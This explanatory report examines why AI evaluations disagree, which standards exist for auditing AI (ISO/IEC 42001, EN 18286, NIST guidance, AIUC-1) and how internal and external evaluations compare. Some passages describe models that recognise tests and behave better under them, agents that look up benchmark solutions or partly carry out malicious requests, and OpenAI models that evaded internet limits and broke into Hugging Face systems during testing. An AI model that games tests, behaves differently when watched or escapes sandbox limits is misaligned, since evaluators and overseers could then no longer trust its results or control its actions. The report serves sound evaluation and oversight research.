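Even the computing resources an evaluator provides can change a score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold, and changed only the limits on resources such as memory. The model scored 6 percentage points higher without limits than with the strictest ones, which is enough to turn a fail at 57% into a pass at 63% if the pass mark is 60%. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes and did not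 significantly change the score. Beyond that, the test became easier because the model could do things that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Outside evaluators often depend on other companies to run the model. Epoch AI ran the same questions on several open models through different hosting companies, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. An evaluator who didn't inspect the transcripts could mistake a hosting fault for a weakness of the model.

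Results on simple tests are easier to reproduce. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores were close to its own measurements. Disagreement is worse for agents, whose scores depend on many more parts of the test setup.

### Grading

Evaluators often use another language model to grade the answers, because human grading is slow. In the second joint exercise, Vij and colleagues compared an AI grader with human annotators. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement arose when the AI grader accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

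Agents were even harder to grade. In the third exercise, two AI graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. Some agents began to carry out a malicious request, then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed them for partial compliance, while some AI graders passed them because they had not completed the task. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin Chinese. If an agent misbehaves in 8 of 100 runs and a lenient grader misses half of these, the evaluator will report a rate of 4% and wrongly pass the agent under a 5% limit.

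Human graders sometimes disagree too. In the third exercise, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In the second, annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Canada's team also pointed out that a question meant to test for copyright violations did not work under Canadian law, because T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright there. In a follow-up study of data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) attributed inconsistent grading, by people and AI, to differing opinions about a task and its context. Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases, but somebody has to decide what the instructions should be.

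### Sampling error

Two evaluators with identical methods can still disagree by chance. If a model succeeds at 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 60%. If the pass mark were 45%, the first evaluator would pass the model, but a second evaluator using 100 similar tasks might well fail it. Halving the margin would take 400 tasks.

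Many AI tests are small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and other settings for one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the fraud and data leak tests of the third joint exercise, each model had 156 tasks per language and one attempt at each, so a difference of 2 percentage points equaled about three tasks.

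Two auditors can run the same test on the same AI system and reach opposite verdicts by chance. Suppose a model passes if it has no failures in 100 independent runs. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing, so two auditors who each run the test will disagree 46% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 3% still has about a 5% chance of passing, so a pass is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. An auditor who has to confirm that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 runs without a failure.

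Error bars help, but they can understate the uncertainty in a score. In the 2024 pilot, the UK reported its SQuAD score with a margin of 0.4 points and the US with a margin of 0.3, yet the scores were more than 9 points apart. The margins clearly left out the effect of different prompts. Repeating the same tasks also has limits. In the third exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but hardly at all between five and ten.

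### Changes of model version

Two evaluators may test different systems under the same product name. The developer may have updated the model between the two tests, or a host may run a compressed copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. The institutes listed model version and compression among the possible causes of different results in their pilot.

An update can reverse a result even if it improves the model overall. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. If a hospital or bank cares about one of those tasks, one auditor may pass the model in March and another may fail it after an update in May. Epoch AI also found that, in its tests, hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones, so a result from right after a release may partly reflect bugs that the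 host will soon fix.

### Models that recognise a test

Beyond these problems, models may behave differently in tests than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI conversations and coding sessions from tests from 333 records from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

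Research is divided on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect may also go in either direction. In the third joint exercise, an agent created a fake identity for a Social Security application while describing the task as a simulation. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real, in which case the test made it look worse than it is.

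Auditors have more reason to worry about a model that looks better than it is. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of real sessions, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 2% of test runs and pass a 5% limit. Larger samples won't help, because even with 10,000 runs the estimate would stay close to 2%.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites an Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A less cautious evaluator could have run the same tests and reported a pass.

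Researchers have partial remedies. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. But an auditor who can only send prompts to a model cannot do this. Reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is also becoming less useful. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, describes a study by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models adapted their behaviour to the person they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company employees tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not.

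Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling could still show whether an earlier test result has held up in real use, which would be useful even if it came too late to prevent the first failures.

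### What a standard could fix

Some of these disagreements come from poor records or inconsistent procedures, which a standard could address now. Others come from things nobody yet knows how to measure.

| Source of disagreement | What a standard could require now | What needs better science |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | A statement of what the score is meant to show; checks for faulty tasks | Evidence that scores predict behaviour in real use |
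| Elicitation | The number of attempts, prompts, tools and token limits; results at several budgets | Estimating a model's best performance from affordable runs |
| Software and hardware | The scaffold, host, and time and memory limits | Separating the model's ability from the effects of its surroundings |
| Grading | Written pass rules; a human check of a sample, with the rate of disagreement | Reliable automated grading of long agent runs |
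| Sampling error | The number of tasks and runs; error bars and what they cover | Estimating the rate of very rare failures |
| Model version | The exact version, settings and test date | Predicting which updates will change a result |
| Test recognition | Any signs of recognition and how the evaluator looked for them | Tests that models cannot recognise, or a way to correct for recognition |

The 2024 pilot suggests that better reporting can resolve some disagreements between evaluators, but not all. The three institutes had recorded their settings, so they could find the cause of the GSM8K gap and nearly close it. On SQuAD, they could use the records to explain the gap but not to remove it, because how much effort to put into prompting depends on what the test is for. The institutes also discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

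UK AISI has given an example of a properly qualified result. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, given the institute's own setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its test suite. A reader can see which conditions another evaluator would have to match, and would know not to apply the figure to a model running with 50 million tokens. In March 2026, the institute noted that some organisations reported such limits but that the practice was not yet consistent.

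Reporting rules cannot make an invalid test valid or stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) recommended that the scope of audits depend partly on how mature the evaluation methods are. On that principle, an auditor might give a firm opinion on how often an agent completes a certain type of coding task, but not yet on whether it behaves well when it detects no sign of monitoring. The shortage of standards does limit auditors, but they could not answer the second question even if the standards were complete.

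### Fixed tests or fixed methods

A standard could go further and require every auditor to use the same tasks. The main objection is that the tasks would soon be out of date. The institutes acknowledged in 2024 that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic ran its hardware experiment on version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks for agents. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, and its developers have removed saturated tasks and repaired others. Prescribed test conditions can also become outdated. According to UK AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until November 2025, when new models began to make good use of it. A standard that set a limit of 2.5 million tokens in summer 2025 would have started to understate the best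 models' abilities within months.

Fixed tests are also easier to game, and the AI system itself can do this without the developer's involvement. Some coding benchmarks use problems from public software projects, so an agent may be able to look up the solutions. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reran one such benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, with the projects' histories hidden and internet access restricted. The stricter setup changed the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point, but that of the newer Opus 4.8 Max by 9.1 points. Cursor has an interest in this finding because it promotes its own private benchmark, but anyone with access to the models could check the result.

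The usual reply is that standards can govern methods and reporting while auditors choose and replace the tasks. Brundage and colleagues take this view, and there are signs that it works. The developers of Terminal-Bench set the resource limits for version 4.0 with the method that Anthropic had published for its experiment on version 2.0. UK AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a protocol for elicitation experiments and a statistical framework for checking AI graders, both from July 2025. Evaluators can apply either one to tasks created later.

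Methods can go out of date too, though probably more slowly than tasks. Earlier researchers measured whether models recognise tests by asking every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can miss some of a model's ability, and chose separate questions for each model. They also found that the choice of real-use transcripts could change how the models ranked. A standard for methods would need regular revision, and it should probably let evaluators depart from it if they explain why.

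Two auditors who follow the same rules for attempts, budgets and error bars could still disagree about whether a model is dangerous if one tests it on Intercode and the other on Cybench. The reason would at least be obvious from their reports. A regulator who needs the same answer from every auditor would have to specify the tasks as well as the method, and keep replacing the tasks as models improve.

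## How consensus standards are made, and which ones exist

Standards bodies are poorly suited to replacing test tasks every few months. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write AI standards together, estimate that a standard takes about three years from first proposal to publication, according to NTIA. Most of that time is spent giving dozens of countries repeated chances to object, which is partly why governments are willing to refer to the finished standards in law.

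### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC do their AI work in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating members and 25 observers. The members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute. Companies have no vote, but their employees can join as experts through a national body.

A new international standard normally goes through six stages:

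1. A national body proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of experts writes a first draft.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft. The working group revises it, several times if necessary, until no important group maintains a serious objection.
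4. In the enquiry stage, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a draft international standard. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
5. National bodies vote yes or no on the final text. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, and review it at least every five years.

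Under these rules, a fairly small minority can block a draft. If all 45 participating members voted in the enquiry and nobody else did, 12 votes against would be enough. When experts do not yet agree on a subject, ISO and IEC can instead publish a technical specification, which needs less support.

The public can comment only from the enquiry stage. In early 2024, ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, was still at the committee stage, and NTIA found that only people who belonged to ISO/IEC or went through their country's national body could read the draft. By the enquiry stage, the drafters have usually settled a standard's structure, so objections to the whole approach come late.

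### Where AI strains the process

Little public data exists on who drafts AI standards or who uses them. To find out, Roberts and Ziosi of the University of Oxford interviewed 50 people who write standards, work for competing organisations, or apply standards in government and business. They focused on one problem, unfair bias in large language models. They chose interviewees for variety and do not present the case as representative of all AI standards, so their findings are better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common those problems are.

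Slowness was a common complaint. According to Roberts and Ziosi, ISO projects run for 18, 24 or 36 months. A 36-month project ending in December 2026 would have begun before NTIA published its report. ISO and IEC have shortcuts, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi consider these still slow relative to the pace of AI development, and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process. Wider participation also takes time. Some interviewees said that many people could not attend consistently, so newcomers reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

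Experts also disagree about what key terms mean. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, told NTIA that a field needs common terminology to advance. Google DeepMind agreed that baseline definitions would help, but expected them to be applied differently by country, sector and use, and wanted them to be able to change. "Fairness", for example, is hard to define in a way that suits every kind of system. Many existing standards assume a system that sorts people or things into categories, such as applicants who do or do not get an interview, so that an auditor can count the outcomes for each group. A language model produces text, which may leave no outcomes to count. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 specification on unwanted bias, covers classification and regression tasks, so an auditor could not simply apply it to a chatbot.

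Reading the standards also costs money. NTIA found that eleven ISO/IEC and IEEE documents mentioned by commenters cost more than $1,700 in total, including $223 for the one that defines AI concepts and terms. Drafts can cost money too, and the German standards body DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for a draft of one European AI standard. These prices might matter to a small charity that wants to comment on several drafts, though hardly to a large company.

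Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. One of the Oxford interviewees said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some said that big companies place experts in several national committees at once, which lets them influence several votes even though each country has only one. Members from the Global South often abstained because they had participated less in the discussions.

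Industry's dominance of SC 42 is uneven. Interviewees said that several developers of advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from it. These developers have no tradition of writing standards and little commercial reason to start, since their models work without a common standard. SC 42 may therefore get too much input from established technology companies and too little from the people who know the most capable models best.

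Technical committees are also uncomfortable with value judgements. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for discrimination, a hiring process raises concern if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. A system that selects 50% of men and 39% of women falls short, because the ratio is 78%. One interviewee said that it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a system that followed a standard based on this rule. An international committee could hardly settle that difference by better measurement. Roberts and Ziosi note that one ISO/IEC technical report avoids dealing directly with fairness by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

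Even a finished standard may go unused. Interviewees said companies had adopted few international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish so many similar documents that some people felt overwhelmed by the choice.

### The standards available in December 2026

As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public quality portal. But an auditor cannot use most of them to determine whether a particular AI system is acceptable.

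ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known consensus standard for AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed two items of direct interest to auditors as under development: ISO/IEC 42007, on designing schemes for assessing AI systems, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on testing them.

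The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like NTIA belongs to the US Department of Commerce, published its own guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. The framework groups the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is free and voluntary, and NIST looks to laws, regulations and other sources for how much risk is tolerable. NIST also writes "profiles", which apply the framework to particular uses such as generative AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that a voluntary framework does not give companies enough incentive to be accountable.

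In 2025, NIST began piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with public comments and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. The topics include documentation of models and datasets, and AI testing, for which NIST released an outline in July 2025. Roberts and Ziosi see the project as a way to speed up drafting and let more people contribute. However, a zero draft can only shorten the early stages, because the national bodies still have to comment and vote, and they may rewrite it.

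In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, for comment. It is closer to what evaluators need day to day because it covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

The table also includes EN 18286, the first European standard written for the EU's AI Act.

| Document and status | What it covers | Requirement or guidance | Can an auditor certify against it? | What it leaves out |
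|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (published 2023) | An organisation's AI management system | Requirements | Yes, the organisation's system but not its models | How well a model must perform; how much risk is acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (published 2025) | Assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | Guidance | No | When an impact is too severe to go ahead |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (published 2025) | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | Requirements | Accreditation bodies use it to assess certifiers | Criteria for judging AI models |
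| ISO/IEC 42007 (under development, July 2026) | Designing schemes to assess AI systems | Guidance | No | The criteria each scheme would use |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series (under development, July 2026) | Testing AI systems | Depends on the part | Not as a complete series | Probably pass marks, which laws or contracts would have to set |
| EN 18286 (published July 2026) | Quality management for providers of AI systems under the EU AI Act | Requirements, with guidance | An auditor can check a provider's quality system against it | Tests of a system's accuracy or security |
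| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (published 2023) | Managing AI risk in any organisation | Voluntary guidance | No | Risk limits |
| NIST zero drafts (pilot since 2025) | Documentation and testing, among other topics | Raw material for standards | No | Approval by a standards body |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Voluntary guidance | No | Pass marks; testing by human attackers |

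NTIA complained that there were too few consensus standards for evaluating AI systems, and that is still largely true. Since 2024, auditors have gained standards for examining how companies manage AI and for checking the certifiers, but far fewer for deciding whether a model passed a test or whether it was the right test.

### What a management-system certificate tells a buyer

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks that it has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks and its systems' effects on people, chooses controls, and reviews whether all this works. The standard lists controls, but a company can leave some out if it justifies doing so. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

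Suppose two companies each sell an agent that cheats in 4% of runs, as in the earlier example. One has set a limit of 5%, tests for cheating every month and records the results, so it could keep its certificate. The other has set a limit of 1%, but its managers ignored the test results, so it could lose its certificate even though its agent is no worse and its stated policy is stricter. The auditor would have judged both companies correctly, because the standard is about whether a company runs its own system properly.

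A buyer can still learn from the certificate that the first company is more likely to notice if the rate of cheating rises to 8%, and that it keeps records another auditor could examine. The certificate also remains valid when the model is updated, but only because it does not depend much on what the model does. Because developers keep changing their language models, the Oxford interviewees suggested that certifying organisations might be better than certifying models.

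Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate did not settle the questions METR considered a year later, such as whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. To answer them, METR needed evidence about the models and how Anthropic's staff used them.

The European Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that the standard and the Act have different concepts of risk and that their management systems have different aims. ISO management standards define risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to the company's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to health, safety and fundamental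 rights. A company could therefore manage risks to its business, such as lawsuits and lost customers, without meeting all of the Act's requirements.

### How the EU AI Act came to depend on standards

Since 1985, the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards bodies. The AI Act follows this model. It requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but providers need a more specific target to design and test against.

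The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards. They do so in a joint committee, JTC 21, where Commission officials advise and observe but do not draft. When a standard is ready, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers may ignore the standard and interpret the law themselves, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out that the guides and legal opinions they might use instead do not give this presumption.

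Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of biometric systems can choose to assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards. If the standards do not exist, providers must use an outside assessor. A lack of standards can therefore create more work for third-party assessors, who then have fewer standards to assess against.

The standards are very late. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records two missed deadlines. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025, the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too.

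In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against a checklist that the European Commission and the standards bodies had agreed. The checklist includes whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. The Commission reported problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation and governance. He attributes these debates to a tension between meeting the deadline and getting the standards right.

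In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group can write faster, but experts outside it have less say over the text.

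EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard approved under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), to its national members for enquiry in October 2025. The members approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and it was published in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, but it had no special legal effect until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the citation to 14 October 2026, almost a year and a half after the original deadline.

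The other harmonised standards for high-risk systems were still under development in October 2026, including drafts on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, data quality, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision. Europe therefore has the same gap as ISO and IEC, because its first finished standard helps an auditor examine the provider's organisation, but the standards that would cover the system itself in more detail are unfinished.

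### What the delay did to the law

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In late 2025, the Commission proposed that companies should have to comply only once standards and other support were in place, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. This would have spared companies from guessing what the law required, but it would also have given anyone who wanted to postpone the law a reason to delay work on the standards.

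The EU's lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

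The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing compliance. It states that the late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is probably the clearest evidence for NTIA's claim that missing standards hold assurance back, since lawmakers postponed a major law partly because of them. But the evidence comes from a legal system designed around standards, and auditors who work under private contracts need not wait for publication in the Official Journal.

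The new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies may have to comply without them. The Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications" to fill such gaps. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but that it could issue guidance and would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

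By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so the formal European process for them had not started. It refers developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool for compliance. But according to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. NTIA thought the lack of standards might be especially serious for foundation models.

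### Who writes Europe's AI standards

In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which makes it more important who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. Under the code of conduct at CEN and CENELEC, participants may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings outside the official minutes. The European Commission said that even on the committee's internal platform, it could see only which national body had appointed an expert.

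The Commission disputed that industry dominates, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on quality and risk management. But a headcount does not show who does the drafting. If some people have 80 hours a week for standards and others have five, those with less time could have less influence even if they are the majority. The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role because the work needs its expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

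In 2024, the Court ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman observed that the Court had not decided whether this extends to minutes, agendas or lists of participants. The Commission argues that drafts and working papers have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. It encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and suggested ways to do so.

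### AIUC-1 and other faster routes

Private organisations can move much faster. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025 and also works on insurance for agents. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An AIUC-1 assessment includes tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data, invent facts or use tools without permission. This goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001, under which an auditor can complete an audit without attacking a model.

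AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it could make 12 revisions during a 36-month ISO project. Certificates last a year, and companies have to repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep them. This schedule suits products that change often, but two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version each agent passed.

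AIUC presents its standard as a complement to SOC 2, an examination that many business customers already demand from software suppliers. An accountant reports on the supplier's controls for security and, if the supplier chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The accountant might check who can access customer data and whether staff lose access when they leave. Such controls matter for an AI agent too, but they do not show whether it will promise a customer a refund that the company does not offer. A supplier that uses both can reuse its evidence on ordinary security and add tests of the agent's behaviour.

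Accountants can also add criteria from another framework to a SOC 2 examination, which is known as SOC 2+. An accountant would have to decide that AIUC-1's criteria are suitable before adding them. For a test of invented facts, suitable criteria would have to clearly define an invented fact and set a limit on them.

Anyone can read AIUC-1's requirements online for free, so in that respect it is more open than an ISO standard. But AIUC decides what goes into it. Although AIUC consults outside specialists, national bodies do not vote on the text, and no rule prevents one interest from dominating. AIUC's business also gives it mixed incentives. An insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail, so it has reason to be strict. It also has reason to keep the standard attainable, because a certificate that few companies can get will not help it sell much insurance. Insurers' involvement has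 worked well before. In the 1890s, insurers backed the laboratory that became UL Solutions because they wanted to know which electrical goods would start fires. However, they had many fires to learn from, while insurers of AI agents have only a short record of claims.

Other organisations produce what are effectively standards. Roberts and Ziosi mention benchmarks from the industry group MLCommons, technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum (which represents leading AI developers) and guidance from government AI institutes. These organisations tend to be quicker than ISO and to work more closely with developers. That closeness gives them better information but may make outsiders trust them less. If several groups publish competing standards, a company can choose the one that is easiest to meet.

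Governments can sometimes get comparable results by testing products themselves. NTIA notes that NIST has tested the accuracy of companies' facial recognition systems since 2002 and published the results, including differences in accuracy by race and gender. One organisation runs the tests, so methods do not differ between evaluators. But this works best for a well-defined task such as matching faces, and a general-purpose agent has no single task to test.

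Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies standardise "trailing-edge" matters, such as management and general procedures for well-understood problems. Industry groups and government institutes would write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, such as methods for testing the newest models, and could revise them quickly. ISO had little success with internet standards, and newer organisations took over, but Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI should go the same way. Internet companies wanted common standards because their equipment had to connect. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies have less reason to develop strict ones without outside pressure.

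The proposal fits what standards bodies have managed to finish, and it would spare them from voting on test questions that will soon be out of date. Its weakness is that whoever maintains the details would hold much of the power. If an ISO standard required "a recognised benchmark" and an industry group maintained that benchmark, the group could make the standard easier to meet by changing the tasks, without a vote by any national body. The standards bodies would need to decide whose specifications count and give outsiders a way to challenge changes. Some of the necessary links exist, since MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, have formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees on AI. But Roberts and Ziosi found that relations with the government institutes, which do much of the work on testing advanced models, appeared weak.

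## How developers' internal evaluations compare with external ones

Developers who test their own models lack consensus standards, just as outside auditors do. Still, NTIA considered internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones in 2024, and therefore appropriate for many companies that build or use AI. If NTIA was right, governments that want results soon have a reason to rely on companies' own tests while independent auditing matures.

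### What NTIA's statement rests on

NTIA cites five commenters: four industry associations (the Information Technology Industry Council, TechNet, BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce) and Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances. All five thought well of internal evaluation, which is unsurprising because outside auditors would examine them or their members. They also know more than most people about what companies do internally, and they may be right. But NTIA does not cite anyone who evaluated the same systems both internally and externally and compared the results.

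NTIA's footnote also compares two different things when it describes the comments as discussing the readiness of internal *assessments* and the immaturity of external assessment *standards*. A company can run a good internal programme without a consensus standard because only its own managers have to accept the criteria, whereas an outside auditor needs criteria that people outside the company will accept. To some extent, the claim that external evaluation is immature therefore repeats the claim that standards are missing.

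NTIA added that the effect of internal evaluations depends on how staff communicate the results within the company and how much management cares, so a company could employ excellent testers and still ignore their findings. "Maturity" therefore has several parts, and an evaluation program can be strong in some and weak in others: access, staff and tools, coverage, repetition, documentation, independence, and effect on decisions. The comparison between internal and external evaluations can also differ between a frontier developer and a public agency that uses a model to allocate housing.

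### Access

A frontier developer's staff can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards, and read the logs of how colleagues use it. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access, and a select few had earlier or deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders often get little information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so a developer could offer a week with a public interface and claim to have complied.

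External evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill even for ordinary access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes companies that block safety research through their terms of service or suspend the accounts of researchers who report flaws.

Some risks are almost impossible to detect from outside a developer. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need to see a developer's internal systems, because nobody can check through a public interface whether those limits will hold. That seems right, but OpenAI's own staff had access to its internal systems and did not prevent the break-in.

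Businesses that buy their AI have less of an advantage over external evaluators than developers do. A hospital may know exactly how its doctors use a diagnostic tool but nothing about the data used to build it. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) describe an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, whose external partners had supplied training data and models. The company's dependence on those vendors limited what both it and the auditors could examine.

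### Staff and tools

Leading developers have designed their safety programmes around internal teams. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a typical process in which internal staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders may confirm the results, bring an independent method or supply missing expertise. An outside programme designed as a supplement will look less extensive than the internal one even if its staff are just as good.

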